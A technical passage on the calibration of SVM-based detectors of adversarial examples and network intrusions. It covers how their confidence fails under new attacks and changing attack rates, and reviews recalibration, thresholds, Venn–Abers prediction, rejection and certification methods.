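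Any two-class detector is overconfident on the images it gets wrong, because its confidence there is at least 0.5 and its accuracy is zero. Budhkar and colleagues describe the increase in ECE as a calibration collapse and point to this overconfidence on misclassified synthetic images. The attack clearly produced many new mistakes of this kind, but the ECE alone does not show how confident the detector was in them, because it also includes underconfidence on images that the detector labelled correctly.

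## When the attack or the attack rate changes

A validator can fail even if its inputs arrive as their senders made them. Attackers may switch to a method the SVM wasn't trained on, attacks may become rarer, or someone may design inputs to get past the validator itself.

### An attack that was missing from training

If only the attack changes, clean inputs keep their old scores and the validator wrongly flags no more of them than before, so any loss of accuracy comes from missed attacks. In the running example, clean inputs score −2 and get the label "clean" with a confidence of 0.990. If inputs from a new attack also score −2, accuracy on a balanced set falls from 100% to 50% and the AUROC falls to 0.5, while average confidence stays at 0.990. An operator who watches for complaints from wrongly blocked users would see no increase.

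Monteiro and colleagues tested how well their SVM, which compares the outputs of two networks, detects unfamiliar attacks. They trained it on one of seven kinds of distortion, tested it on the other six, and repeated this for each kind. One of them, JSMA, alters the pixels that most influence a network's output. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The table gives the SVM's accuracy on the distortion it trained on and its lowest accuracy on any other.

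| Training distortion | MNIST, same distortion | MNIST, worst other | CIFAR-10, same distortion | CIFAR-10, worst other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93% | 78% | 93% | 89% |
| Iterative FGSM | 91% | 87% | 93% | 91% |
| JSMA | 92% | 91% | 93% | 90% |
| DeepFool | 92% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| Blur | 98% | 54% | 97% | 67% |
| Gaussian noise | 96% | 62% | 95% | 77% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 93% | 76% | 94% | 72% |

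Monteiro and colleagues conclude that detection generalizes to unseen attacks. This holds mainly for the SVMs trained on the four gradient-based attacks, which were at least 90% accurate in 43 of 48 tests on other distortions. The SVMs trained on blur or noise reached that accuracy in only 7 of 36 tests, and each was least accurate on DeepFool or JSMA.

An SVM's accuracy on the distortion it was trained on was a poor predictor of its accuracy on others. The SVM trained on blurred digits had the highest accuracy in the table on its own distortion (98%) and the lowest on a different one (54%, on DeepFool). If it still passed about 98% of the clean images, it caught only about one in ten DeepFool images. An SVM trained on DeepFool was 91% accurate on blurred digits.

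One likely reason is that blur must distort an image far more than DeepFool does to change a network's answer. On CIFAR-10, blur's average squared change was 30 times as large as DeepFool's. An SVM trained on blurred images may learn to associate attacks with strong disagreement between the two networks. The amount of distortion can't be the whole explanation, though, because salt-and-pepper noise distorted the digits even more than blur did, and the SVM trained on it was still 84% accurate on DeepFool.

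All the images came from the collections used to train the two networks. Networks usually agree more on images they were trained on, so new clean images would probably cause more false alarms than these results suggest. The results also don't include confidence, so they don't show how confident the blur-trained SVM was about the images it missed.

### New attacks on a computer network

*When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (Alalawi, 2026) measured confidence under new attacks, but for network traffic rather than inputs to a neural network. The classifiers were logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forest and XGBoost), not SVMs.

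The study used two public datasets of simulated normal and malicious traffic, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. NSL-KDD's official test file includes 17 types of attack that are missing from its training file. UNSW-NB15 has the same attack categories in both files. Alalawi tested each classifier on a held-out part of the training file and then on the official test file. The last column below gives the ECE after recalibration on a labelled quarter of the test file, measured on the other three quarters.

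| Dataset | Classifier | ECE, training file | ECE, test file | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Logistic regression | 0.007 | 0.209 | 0.058 |
| NSL-KDD | Random forest | 0.006 | 0.170 | 0.064 |
| NSL-KDD | XGBoost | 0.000 | 0.206 | 0.042 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Logistic regression | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.013 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.009 |

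Both test files differed clearly from the training data: a separate classifier could tell training records from test records with an AUROC of 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15. But calibration failed only on the dataset with new types of attack. This comparison doesn't show that the new attacks were the cause, because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

XGBoost still recognized 97% of the normal records in NSL-KDD's test file, as one would expect if mainly the attacks had changed. It recognized only 8% of "remote-to-local" attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine.

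In a more controlled test, Alalawi trained XGBoost to separate attacks from normal traffic in the UNSW-NB15 data, leaving one attack family out of the training data each time. For six of the seven families, XGBoost still caught at least 98% of the attacks when the family was left out. For Fuzzers, which send random data to a program to make it fail, leaving the family out reduced the share caught from 90% to 40%.

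Fuzzers were also the hardest family to separate from normal traffic. A classifier trained to do so had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with at least 0.997 for every other family. Being unlike the other attacks didn't make a family similarly hard to detect. Shellcode and Worms were slightly more distinctive than Fuzzers, but XGBoost caught nearly all of them without having seen them in training. Alalawi calls the link between resembling normal traffic and being missed an association rather than a demonstrated mechanism, and a single exceptional family is weak evidence for a rule.

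An AUROC of 0.942 is still high, so the features could separate most Fuzzers from normal traffic, but the boundary XGBoost had learned missed 60% of them. XGBoost's confidence in those misses is less clear. The average probability of "normal" was 0.59 across all Fuzzers, including the 40% that XGBoost caught. Depending on the probabilities for those caught, the average for the missed 60% could have been anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.98.

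Recalibration didn't help with Fuzzers, even when the recalibration data included labelled Fuzzers. The share caught fell from 40% to 34%. On NSL-KDD, however, recalibration raised the share of remote-to-local attacks that XGBoost recognized from 8% to 55%. Recalibrating on a sample of 100 labelled records cut XGBoost's ECE from 0.206 to 0.047, even though each sample included only four to eight of the 17 new attack types. Recalibrating on records from the training file didn't lower the ECE, which was 0.208.

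Much of the NSL-KDD failure came from a misplaced threshold. If a missed attack counts as ten false alarms, XGBoost's original probabilities led to an average loss of 1.65 false alarms per record. Choosing a new threshold on labelled test records reduced the loss to 0.13, as did recalibration. Flagging every record would have given a loss of 0.43, because about 43% of the test records were normal, so the scores must still have separated many attacks from normal traffic. Fuzzers probably had scores that were also common in normal traffic, which no new threshold or probability curve can fix.

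### When attacks become rarer

A validator's probabilities can become wrong even if the SVM, the clean inputs and the attack all stay the same. Builders often calibrate on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, while attacks in operation may make up 1% of inputs or less. As in the derivation of Platt's curve, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input with score f is adversarial:

p / (1 − p) = [P(f | adversarial) / P(f | clean)] × [π / (1 − π)]

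where π is the attack rate. The first factor, the likelihood ratio, doesn't depend on π, so it cancels out when one compares the odds at the old rate π with the odds at a new rate π′:

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [π′ / (1 − π′)] × [(1 − π) / π]

On the running example's curve, a score of +2 corresponds to a probability of 0.990, or odds of 101 to 1. The builders fitted that curve at an attack rate of 50%, so the last factor is 1. At a new rate of 1%, the middle factor is 1/99. The odds fall to 101 to 99, a probability of about 0.505.

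Counting inputs gives the same answer. Of 20,000 inputs at a 1% attack rate, 200 are adversarial and 19,800 are clean. Suppose the score +2 occurs in 50.5% of the adversarial inputs and 0.5% of the clean ones, a ratio of 101 to 1. Then 101 adversarial and 99 clean inputs have this score, so the probability that an input with this score is adversarial is 101/200, or 0.505.

| Score | Attack rate 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
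|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| +2 | 0.990 | 0.918 | 0.505 | 0.092 |
| +4 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.911 |

When the attack rate changes, only B changes in Platt's formula. At a 1% attack rate, the probability that an input is adversarial reaches 0.5 at a score of 1.99 instead of zero, so an input that scores +1.5 is more likely clean than adversarial.

The same problem occurs in medicine when a disease is rarer in one hospital than in another. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) uses this kind of correction to adapt predictions of antibiotic resistance to the local resistance rate. Like Platt scaling, the correction leaves the AUROC unchanged.

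### Why the ECE can miss it

Suppose the validator misclassifies one in 102 adversarial inputs, scoring them −2, and one in 102 clean inputs, scoring them +2. At a 50% attack rate, a confidence of 0.990 is then exactly right. At a 1% attack rate, the validator still labels 101 of every 102 inputs correctly with an average confidence of 0.990, so the ECE on the chosen label is zero at both rates. But at the 1% rate, only about half of the inputs it flags are adversarial.

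The ECE on the probability of "adversarial" is hardly more informative. It rises from zero to only 0.019, because the flagged inputs, whose probability is wrong by 0.485, are 2% of the total. An operator who blocks flagged inputs would do better to check a sample of them.

### What the correction needs

The correction works only if the original probabilities were accurate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log odds keeps its size after the correction, but the resulting error in the probability can grow or shrink. For a validator calibrated on easy data, it can grow enormously. In the running example, the probability at a score of +2 depends on the number of held-out inputs:

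| Held-out inputs per group | Probability at a 50% attack rate | Corrected for a 1% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

The three original probabilities differ by less than 0.1, but the corrected ones range from "probably clean" to "probably adversarial". The held-out data contain no mistakes, so they can't show how rare a clean input with a score of +2 is. Isotonic regression gives the same score a probability of exactly 1, which stays at 1 for any attack rate above zero. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) describes the same problem with a probability of zero, which rescaling can't change either.

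The correction also needs the new attack rate, which operators seldom know. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses the general problem of estimating how common each class has become after deployment, and notes that classifiers often need calibration before this estimation.

Such estimates of the attack rate become misleading if the attack changes too. If attackers switch to a method that the validator misses completely, it flags fewer inputs, just as it would if the attack rate had fallen. The correction then lowers every probability of "adversarial", so the missed attacks get an even higher probability of "clean".

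The correction assumes label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) contrasts this with covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. A new attack can violate both assumptions, because it changes what adversarial inputs look like and can put them in regions of the input space where nearly every input used to be clean.

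### An SVM filter at four attack rates

*AESOP* reports a test of an actual SVM at different attack rates. The SVM screened images for the traffic-monitoring system described earlier, which discarded any image the SVM labelled adversarial. The SVM's training set contained 900 clean and 90 attacked images. The paper doesn't describe the features or kernel, and it reports no probabilities.

| Attack rate | Attacked images per run | Images discarded in each run |
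|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 8 |
| 10% | 10 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| 5% | 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 |
| 1% | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 |

The filter apparently discarded none of the 100 clean images in a separate run, so the discarded images in the table were probably all attacked.

*AESOP* reports that the filter was about as bad as no defence when every input was adversarial. It attributes this to the inability of any learned boundary to separate clean from adversarial inputs in that situation. Separability can't explain the result, because a test without clean inputs doesn't measure separability. The SVM also labels each image separately, regardless of the other inputs, and it caught eight of the ten.

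The two attacked images that the filter missed led to 1,895 licence-plate checks, compared with 9,315 for all ten attacked images without a filter and six for ten clean images. The filter therefore prevented about 80% of the extra checks, roughly the share of attacks it caught, but the remaining load was still about 300 times normal. Catching 80% of attacks is not enough when each missed one adds this much work, though the same figure might look respectable in a test of accuracy.

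*AESOP* calls the results at a 1% attack rate bimodal because the system processed either about 0.67 or about 0.30 images per second. Each run contained only one attacked image, which the filter either caught or missed, so we should expect two outcomes. The filter missed the image in two of the five runs, but that doesn't show that it works worse when attacks are rare. A filter that catches 80% of attacked images would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time.

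The test is too small to establish the catch rate. Catching eight of ten attacked images is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The identical results at a 10% attack rate suggest that all five runs used the same ten attacked images.

It also doesn't establish how often a flag would be correct at a 1% attack rate. A filter that wrongly flags 3% of clean images has about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a test of 100. If that filter also caught 80% of attacks, only about one flag in five would be correct, whereas every flag would be correct if the filter never flagged a clean image.

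### Inputs designed to get past the validator

Attackers can choose inputs to mislead a detector, and they can also target confidence alone. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) showed that altered images can severely distort the confidence of image-classification networks without changing the predicted labels. The paper didn't test SVMs, but its result shows that stable labels are not evidence of reliable confidence.

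*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) partly answers how much protection any validator can offer against an attacker who is free to choose the worst possible alteration. It compares robust classifiers with robust detectors, where "detector" means the protected model and the validator together. A robust classifier gives the right label for every alteration of an input up to a certain size. A robust detector may reject altered inputs instead, but it must never accept one and give it a wrong label. It must also label the unaltered input correctly, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything.

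Tramèr proved that a detector robust to alterations up to size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to alterations up to ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within a distance of ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker alters an image by at most ε/2. The original image is then within the search range, and the detector accepts it, so the search will find at least one image. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, and therefore at most ε from the original. The detector never accepts an image with a wrong label within that distance, so the label must be right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

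Conversely, a classifier robust to ε/2 yields a detector robust to ε, with some loss of accuracy on clean inputs. If computing time doesn't matter, rejection therefore lets a system withstand alterations twice as large, but no larger.

### A check on published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to test whether the claims for 14 published detectors were plausible. The claim for one detector implied 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for alterations up to size 2.9. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 75% robust accuracy up to size 1.45, but the best one known at the time reached only 30% at that size. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Unless these detectors were an unrecognized breakthrough, they were much less robust than claimed. Stronger attacks later broke several of them.

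Most of these detectors had been tested only on a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as estimates of the worst case. A validator's builders don't contradict the theorem if they claim only that it detects FGSM and DeepFool images made in a particular way. But it is a mistake to treat such results, or a confidence fitted to them, as evidence about every small alteration.

The theorem concerns wrong labels, so a detector may accept an altered input if the protected model still classifies it correctly. It therefore doesn't cover attacks that only waste computation. The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an altered patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't have this property.

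### What the result leaves open about computing cost

The search in step 2 could be impractically slow, because the inputs a neural network accepts can form a very complicated region. Tramèr's theorem shows that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier without new training data, but it doesn't show that the classifier would be fast or that a fast detector is impossible. Tramèr still found the 12 claims suspicious, because a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers.

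Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study the case where the attacker and defender both have limited computing power. They prove that every learnable classification task has an attack that defeats every defender with no more than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing power, a defence that withstands every attacker with no more than roughly the square root of the defender's, or both. The defence may either answer the attacker's inputs correctly or flag them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs. The theorem doesn't show which of the two exists for a task such as recognizing traffic signs.

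Efficient detection with a guarantee is possible for some attacks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) says Tramèr's construction needs too much computation to deploy and proposes a method that needs less. The method uses a limit on how fast the protected model's outputs can change as the input changes. Because of this limit, a small alteration that moves an input across a decision boundary can't move it far beyond, so the model's preference for the wrong label must be weak. The detector can catch every such attack by rejecting inputs for which the model's preference is weak enough. It would also have to reject clean inputs near a boundary, and the guarantee covers only alterations within the chosen size.

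## What recalibration, thresholds and abstention can repair

Recalibration is the easiest way to correct a validator's wrong probabilities. It needs labelled inputs from the new conditions but no change to the SVM.

### Recalibrating the two failures

In case A of the running example, a transformation gave clean and adversarial inputs the same score, +1.6. In case B, it moved clean inputs to +0.5 and adversarial ones to +4.5. Suppose the operator labels 100 transformed inputs of each kind and refits Platt's curve. In case A, all the inputs share one score and so must share one probability. The best fit is 0.5, because half of them are adversarial. In case B, the new curve is the old one moved 2.5 units to the right:

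p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.31(f − 2.5)))

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, old curve | 50% | 0.976 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.5 |
| Case A, new curve | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Case B, old curve | 50% | 0.880 | 0.380 | 0.289 | 1 |
| Case B, new curve | 100% | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Recalibration fully restores case B. In case A, it removes the overconfidence, but detection stays at chance. The new probability still helps an operator who loses 9 units for each clean input blocked and 1 for each adversarial input missed, and who therefore blocks only when the probability exceeds 0.9. With the old curve, this operator blocks all 200 inputs and loses 900 units. With the new curve, the operator lets them all through and loses 100, the same as without a validator.

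In case B, two labelled inputs, one clean and one adversarial, would be enough to restore the accuracy by putting the threshold at 2.5, although Platt's softened targets would keep the confidence at 0.67. Real scores scatter, so a validator in practice needs more labels, but 100 labelled records removed most of XGBoost's calibration error in one of Alalawi's tests.

An operator who knows the transformation can apply it to the original calibration images and keep their labels, so labeling takes almost no extra work. Labeled examples of a new attack are harder to get, because someone first has to obtain examples of the attack.

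A single curve may not be enough if only some inputs pass through the transformation. Suppose it raises scores by 4, so that transformed clean inputs score +2, the same as untransformed adversarial ones. If half of the inputs are transformed, a single curve can reach at most 75% accuracy, because it has to give the same probability to every input that scores +2. Separate curves for transformed and untransformed inputs would restore 100% accuracy, but the operator would have to know which inputs had been transformed.

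### A threshold from clean inputs alone

An operator without attack examples can't fit a probability curve, but can still choose how often the validator flags clean inputs. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use the following rule for a false-alarm rate of α:

1. Score n clean inputs that played no part in training, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Take the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
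3. Flag any later input that scores above it.

With 99 clean inputs and α = 0.05, k is 95. A later clean input's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the old scores, and five of those places are above the threshold. This argument requires the old and new clean inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. With fewer than 19 clean inputs, k is larger than n, so the rule can't provide a 5% threshold.

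In case B, the rule sets the threshold at +0.5 and the validator catches every adversarial input, although the operator has never seen one. In case A, the threshold is +1.6 and nothing scores above it, so the validator raises no false alarms but misses every attack.

Yun and colleagues tested the rule on a detector trained only on clean images. The detector isn't an SVM, but the rule works with any score. Small auxiliary networks reconstruct the protected model's earlier layers from its last one, and large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. A second measure compares the effect of mild image changes on the model's output with their effect on its internal values. With a threshold set on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the detector flagged 279 of another 5,000, or 5.58%. The 95% interval is 4.98% to 6.25%, so the result is compatible with the nominal 5%.

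The 5% false-alarm rate holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate can be higher with an unlucky set. When the researchers repeatedly drew only 100 calibration images, the false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and exceeded about 8% in one draw out of twenty.

The next test changed the clean images without attacking them. The table shows the false-alarm rates with the old threshold and with a threshold reset on images changed in the same way.

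| Change to clean images | Old threshold | Reset threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |

Resetting the threshold worked for all five changes without retraining the detector. But the figures cover only clean images, so they don't show how many attacks the detector would still catch. Nearly four in five clean pixelated images scored above the old threshold, so the new one must be much higher, and an attack would have to score above it to be flagged.

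Resetting a threshold also corrects only for the kinds of changes in the calibration sample. In a related experiment, Yun and colleagues used a score that needs the unaltered original for comparison, which a deployed validator wouldn't have. A threshold set on cropped images wrongly flagged 27% of mirrored images and 22% of noisy ones. Setting the threshold on all three kinds together brought the false-alarm rates to between 4% and 6%, but it caught only 88% of attacks, compared with 96% for the threshold set on cropped images alone. A threshold that has to accept a wider range of clean inputs can miss more attacks.

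Even with the right false-alarm rate, the share of adversarial images the detector misses depends on the attack method. At 5% false alarms, the trained detector caught 99% of PGD images but only 85% of FGSM images.

The best false-alarm rate also depends on the attack rate. Yun and colleagues count an attacked image as handled if the detector flags it or the protected model still labels it correctly, and a clean image as handled if the model labels it correctly and the detector doesn't flag it. In a test with FGSM where half the images were attacked, 90.9% of images were handled at a 10% false-alarm rate and 81.6% at a 1% false-alarm rate. At a 1% attack rate, the figures were 84.7% and 91.6%. Based on the model's accuracy figures, 91.8% would be handled at that attack rate without any detector. If all errors count equally, even the strictest threshold is worth using only when more than about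 1.6% of inputs are attacks.

### Two probabilities instead of one

A single probability doesn't show how much data supports it. Venn–Abers prediction gives each input two probabilities, and a wide gap between them indicates uncertainty. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced the method as a modification of isotonic regression. Peck, Goossens and Saeys (2020), in *Detecting adversarial manipulation using inductive Venn-ABERS predictors*, describe the inductive version, which works with the scores of any trained classifier, including an SVM:

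1. Score a labelled calibration set that the SVM did not see in training.
2. Add the new input to this set with the label "clean", fit isotonic regression, and call the new input's probability p₀.
3. Change its label to "adversarial", fit again, and call the result p₁.

The six images in the earlier threshold example scored −1.5, −0.4, −0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 2.1, with labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Suppose a new image scores 1.0. If we label it clean, the labels in order of score become 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Isotonic regression merges the two pairs that are in the wrong order, so the new image gets p₀ = 0.5. If we label it adversarial, it gets p₁ = 1. The difference is large because there are only six calibration images, so one new label has a large effect.

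*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives the usual formula for combining the two probabilities into one:

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

This is 0.67 for the new image. The next table shows the method applied to the running example, still using the 200 calibration inputs from before the transformation.

| Score of new input | p₀ | p₁ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (clean, case B) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
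| +1.6 (any input, case A) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| +2 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.990 |
| +65 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.990 |

Platt's curve gave every input in case A a confidence of 0.976. Venn–Abers prediction gives these inputs the widest possible gap because no calibration input scored between −2 and +2. The gap is a correct warning to the operator and requires no new labels. If a transformation raised the scores of clean inputs to +2, they would get the same narrow gap as the old adversarial inputs, and the combined probability would be wrong by 0.99. The stray input at +65 also gets a narrow gap, because isotonic regression treats it like the nearest calibration inputs.

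### What the Venn–Abers guarantee covers

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that, of the two probabilities, the one computed with the input's true label is perfectly calibrated. Among inputs for which this probability is 0.9, nine in ten are adversarial. But nobody knows the true label when an input arrives, so there is no way to tell which probability to trust.

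*Classifier Calibration at Scale* claims that the true probability is guaranteed to lie between p₀ and p₁, and Peck and colleagues also treat them as lower and upper bounds. But the true probability can fall outside this range by chance. Suppose 80% of inputs with a score of +2 are adversarial, and ten calibration inputs have this score. There is an 11% chance that all ten are adversarial. If they are, and inputs with lower scores are less often adversarial, p₀ is 10/11, or 0.91, and p₁ is 1, so the true probability of 0.80 is below both.

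The proof depends on exchangeability. Isotonic regression, fitted to the calibration inputs and the new input with its true label, gives each group of merged inputs the average of their labels, so the errors in each group add up to zero. Under exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be any member of this combined set, so its expected error is zero. A compressed image or a new attack isn't exchangeable with uncompressed images and old attacks, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

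Peck and colleagues nevertheless use the gap to detect attacks, rejecting any input for which the gap is too wide. They apply the method to the model being protected, which has two classes, so p₀ and p₁ are probabilities of one of those classes rather than of "adversarial". They report that this also resisted attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. The MultIVAP algorithm in *Calibrated Multi-Probabilistic Prediction as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* builds on the method to defend models with more than two classes. In experiments on five image-classification tasks, it increased robustness with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

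These results are experimental evidence, and the calibration theorem adds little to them. An attacker chooses inputs because they behave differently from the calibration data, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the inputs the defence is supposed to catch.

### Rejecting inputs far from every known class

Abstention means the system refuses to answer. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) describes a version called neural reject, which attaches an RBF SVM to the protected model's last hidden layer. This SVM learns to separate the model's own classes, such as stop signs and speed limits, and needs no adversarial examples for training. It gives each input one score per class. If the highest score exceeds a threshold θ, the system returns that class; otherwise, it rejects the input.

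For example, with θ = 0.4, the system answers if the scores are −0.2, 1.3 and −0.9, but rejects the input if they are −0.8, −0.7 and −0.9. An input that resembles no training image should produce low scores for every class, as in the second case. With an RBF kernel, each class's score for such an input approaches that class's constant b. In the earlier example of a tight cluster surrounded by scattered inputs, b was 0.8 in favour of the scattered group. If every class forms a tight cluster among the others, b is negative for every class, and the system rejects the remote input. The system reliably rejects remote inputs only if θ is at least as large as every class's b.

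A two-class SVM that separates clean from adversarial inputs has no built-in way to abstain, so it may label an input far from its training data "clean". One could add a rule that rejects inputs with scores near the SVM's constant b, but it would probably also reject some ordinary inputs close to the boundary.

Sotgiu (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, extends neural reject to several layers. This method, deep neural rejection, uses an RBF SVM for each chosen layer and a final RBF SVM to combine their scores. It can therefore reject an input that looks unusual at an earlier layer, even if the input looks normal at the last layer.

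The main drawback is that the system also rejects clean inputs. Sotgiu set θ so that it rejected 10% of them on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. If 1% of 10,000 inputs were attacks, the system would wrongly reject 990 clean inputs and correctly reject at most 100 attacks, so at least nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. A lower θ rejects fewer clean inputs but accepts more attacks.

Rejection also depends on the attack moving the input away from the training data. An attacker who knows the system can instead push an image towards the middle of another class, where the SVM accepts it. Sotgiu found that the defence worked best when the attacker didn't know about it. Rejection also comes too late for many attacks that waste computation, because the protected model has to run at least as far as the layers the SVMs examine.

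Comparing every input with many support vectors takes time, especially at several layers. FADER replaces the SVMs with RBF networks, which use the same kind of similarity function but let the designer choose how many reference points to use. Training can also move these points, whereas support vectors are always training examples. In tests by Crecchi and colleagues, FADER needed up to 73 times fewer reference points on handwritten digits and up to 50 times fewer on CIFAR-10, without losing accuracy on clean or attacked images. Abstention then takes less computation, but the detector doesn't reject a smaller share of clean inputs at the chosen threshold.

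### Retraining on transformed examples

If the features still separate clean from adversarial inputs but the old scores don't, the SVM has to be retrained. The obvious method is to apply the expected transformations to the training images and keep their labels. This can restore detection in case A, where recalibration can't.

However, mixing transformed and untransformed examples can leave a linear SVM unable to separate the classes. In the earlier two-feature example, smoothing moved an adversarial input to (1.5, 1.5). The original training set has a clean input at (2, 2) and an adversarial one at (3, 3). The clean input lies on the line between the two adversarial ones, so no straight boundary can separate it from both. An RBF kernel could, and so could using separate SVMs for smoothed and unsmoothed inputs.

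Retraining the SVM to handle new attacks requires new attack examples. Crecchi and colleagues note that generating attacks while training a large network can take a lot of computation, and that such training protects against specific attack algorithms. The SVM retrains quickly, but its builders still have to attack the protected model to produce the examples.

Builders can also retrain the protected model so that fewer missed attacks do harm. Villani (2025) proposes Multi-Shield, which combines an adversarially trained model with a rejection module that uses both images and text.

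Yun and colleagues measured how much such a combination can help. They altered CIFAR-10 images that the protected model had labelled correctly, using attacks designed to fool both the model and the detector. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 77% to 79% of the attacked images fooled both, compared with 6% to 7% when the model was adversarially trained. These figures apply to pixel changes of at most 8/255, and stronger attacks on the detector may exist.

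### Guaranteed limits on calibration error

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised an ImageNet classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.7% to 47.2% with pixel changes of at most 2/255, without changing any predicted label. They therefore looked for an upper limit on the calibration error that such changes can cause.

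Their method starts from a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to an input many times and combines the answers. For each input, existing theorems give a radius R within which no alteration can change the label, and a lowest and highest possible confidence, l and u. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

The worst case for the Brier score is easy to find. The attacker lowers the confidence in every correct label to l and raises the confidence in every wrong one to u:

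worst Brier = (1/N) Σ [cᵢ(1 − lᵢ)² + (1 − cᵢ)uᵢ²]

where cᵢ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This Brier score uses the confidence in the chosen label. For example, a classifier that labels 90 of 100 inputs correctly with a confidence of 0.9 has a score of 0.09. If an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 0.7 and 0.97, the worst score is 0.175.

The ECE is harder to bound because a change in confidence can move an input into another bin. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst combination of confidences and bins, so their bound on the ECE is approximate. They also train classifiers on attacks that target calibration, which can improve the certified values.

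The limits cover only alterations within the chosen radius, and only inputs whose labels are certified for at least that radius. JPEG compression and resizing can easily change an image by more than that. The limits also don't cover changes in the attack rate.

Applying this kind of certificate to a validator creates a further problem. If the validator labels a photograph "clean" and the certificate guarantees that no alteration up to size R can change this label, the validator will also label any adversarial version within that distance "clean". Stable labels are useful for a protected model, because a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign, but a validator has to change its label when someone makes a small harmful alteration. Certified calibration therefore suits the protected model's confidence much better than the validator's.

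### What to report

A test report should list its results separately for untouched inputs, for each transformation at each strength, and for each attack absent from training. For each of these conditions, it should give:

- the number of clean and adversarial inputs, and the attack rate expected in operation
- the accuracy, with the share of adversarial inputs caught and the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged
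- the average confidence and the ECE, with the bins used and whether the ECE refers to the chosen label or to the probability of "adversarial"
- the AUROC of the raw scores
- the same measures after any repair, on inputs that played no part in it

Every measure needs a confidence interval. If a validator labels 100 of 200 inputs correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 43% to 57%. For the other measures, one can resample the test set many times and recompute the measure each time, keeping the clean and attacked versions of each photograph together. Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias of the ECE. To estimate that bias, one can replace the true labels with random ones drawn from the validator's own probabilities and recompute the ECE. The validator is perfectly calibrated for these random labels, so its ECE would be zero without the bias.

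A validator's accuracy is hard to interpret without the attack rate. If a validator catches 80% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs, its accuracy is 87.5% when half of the inputs are attacks and 94.9% when 1% are. Over the same change, the share of its flags that are correct falls from 94% to 14%.
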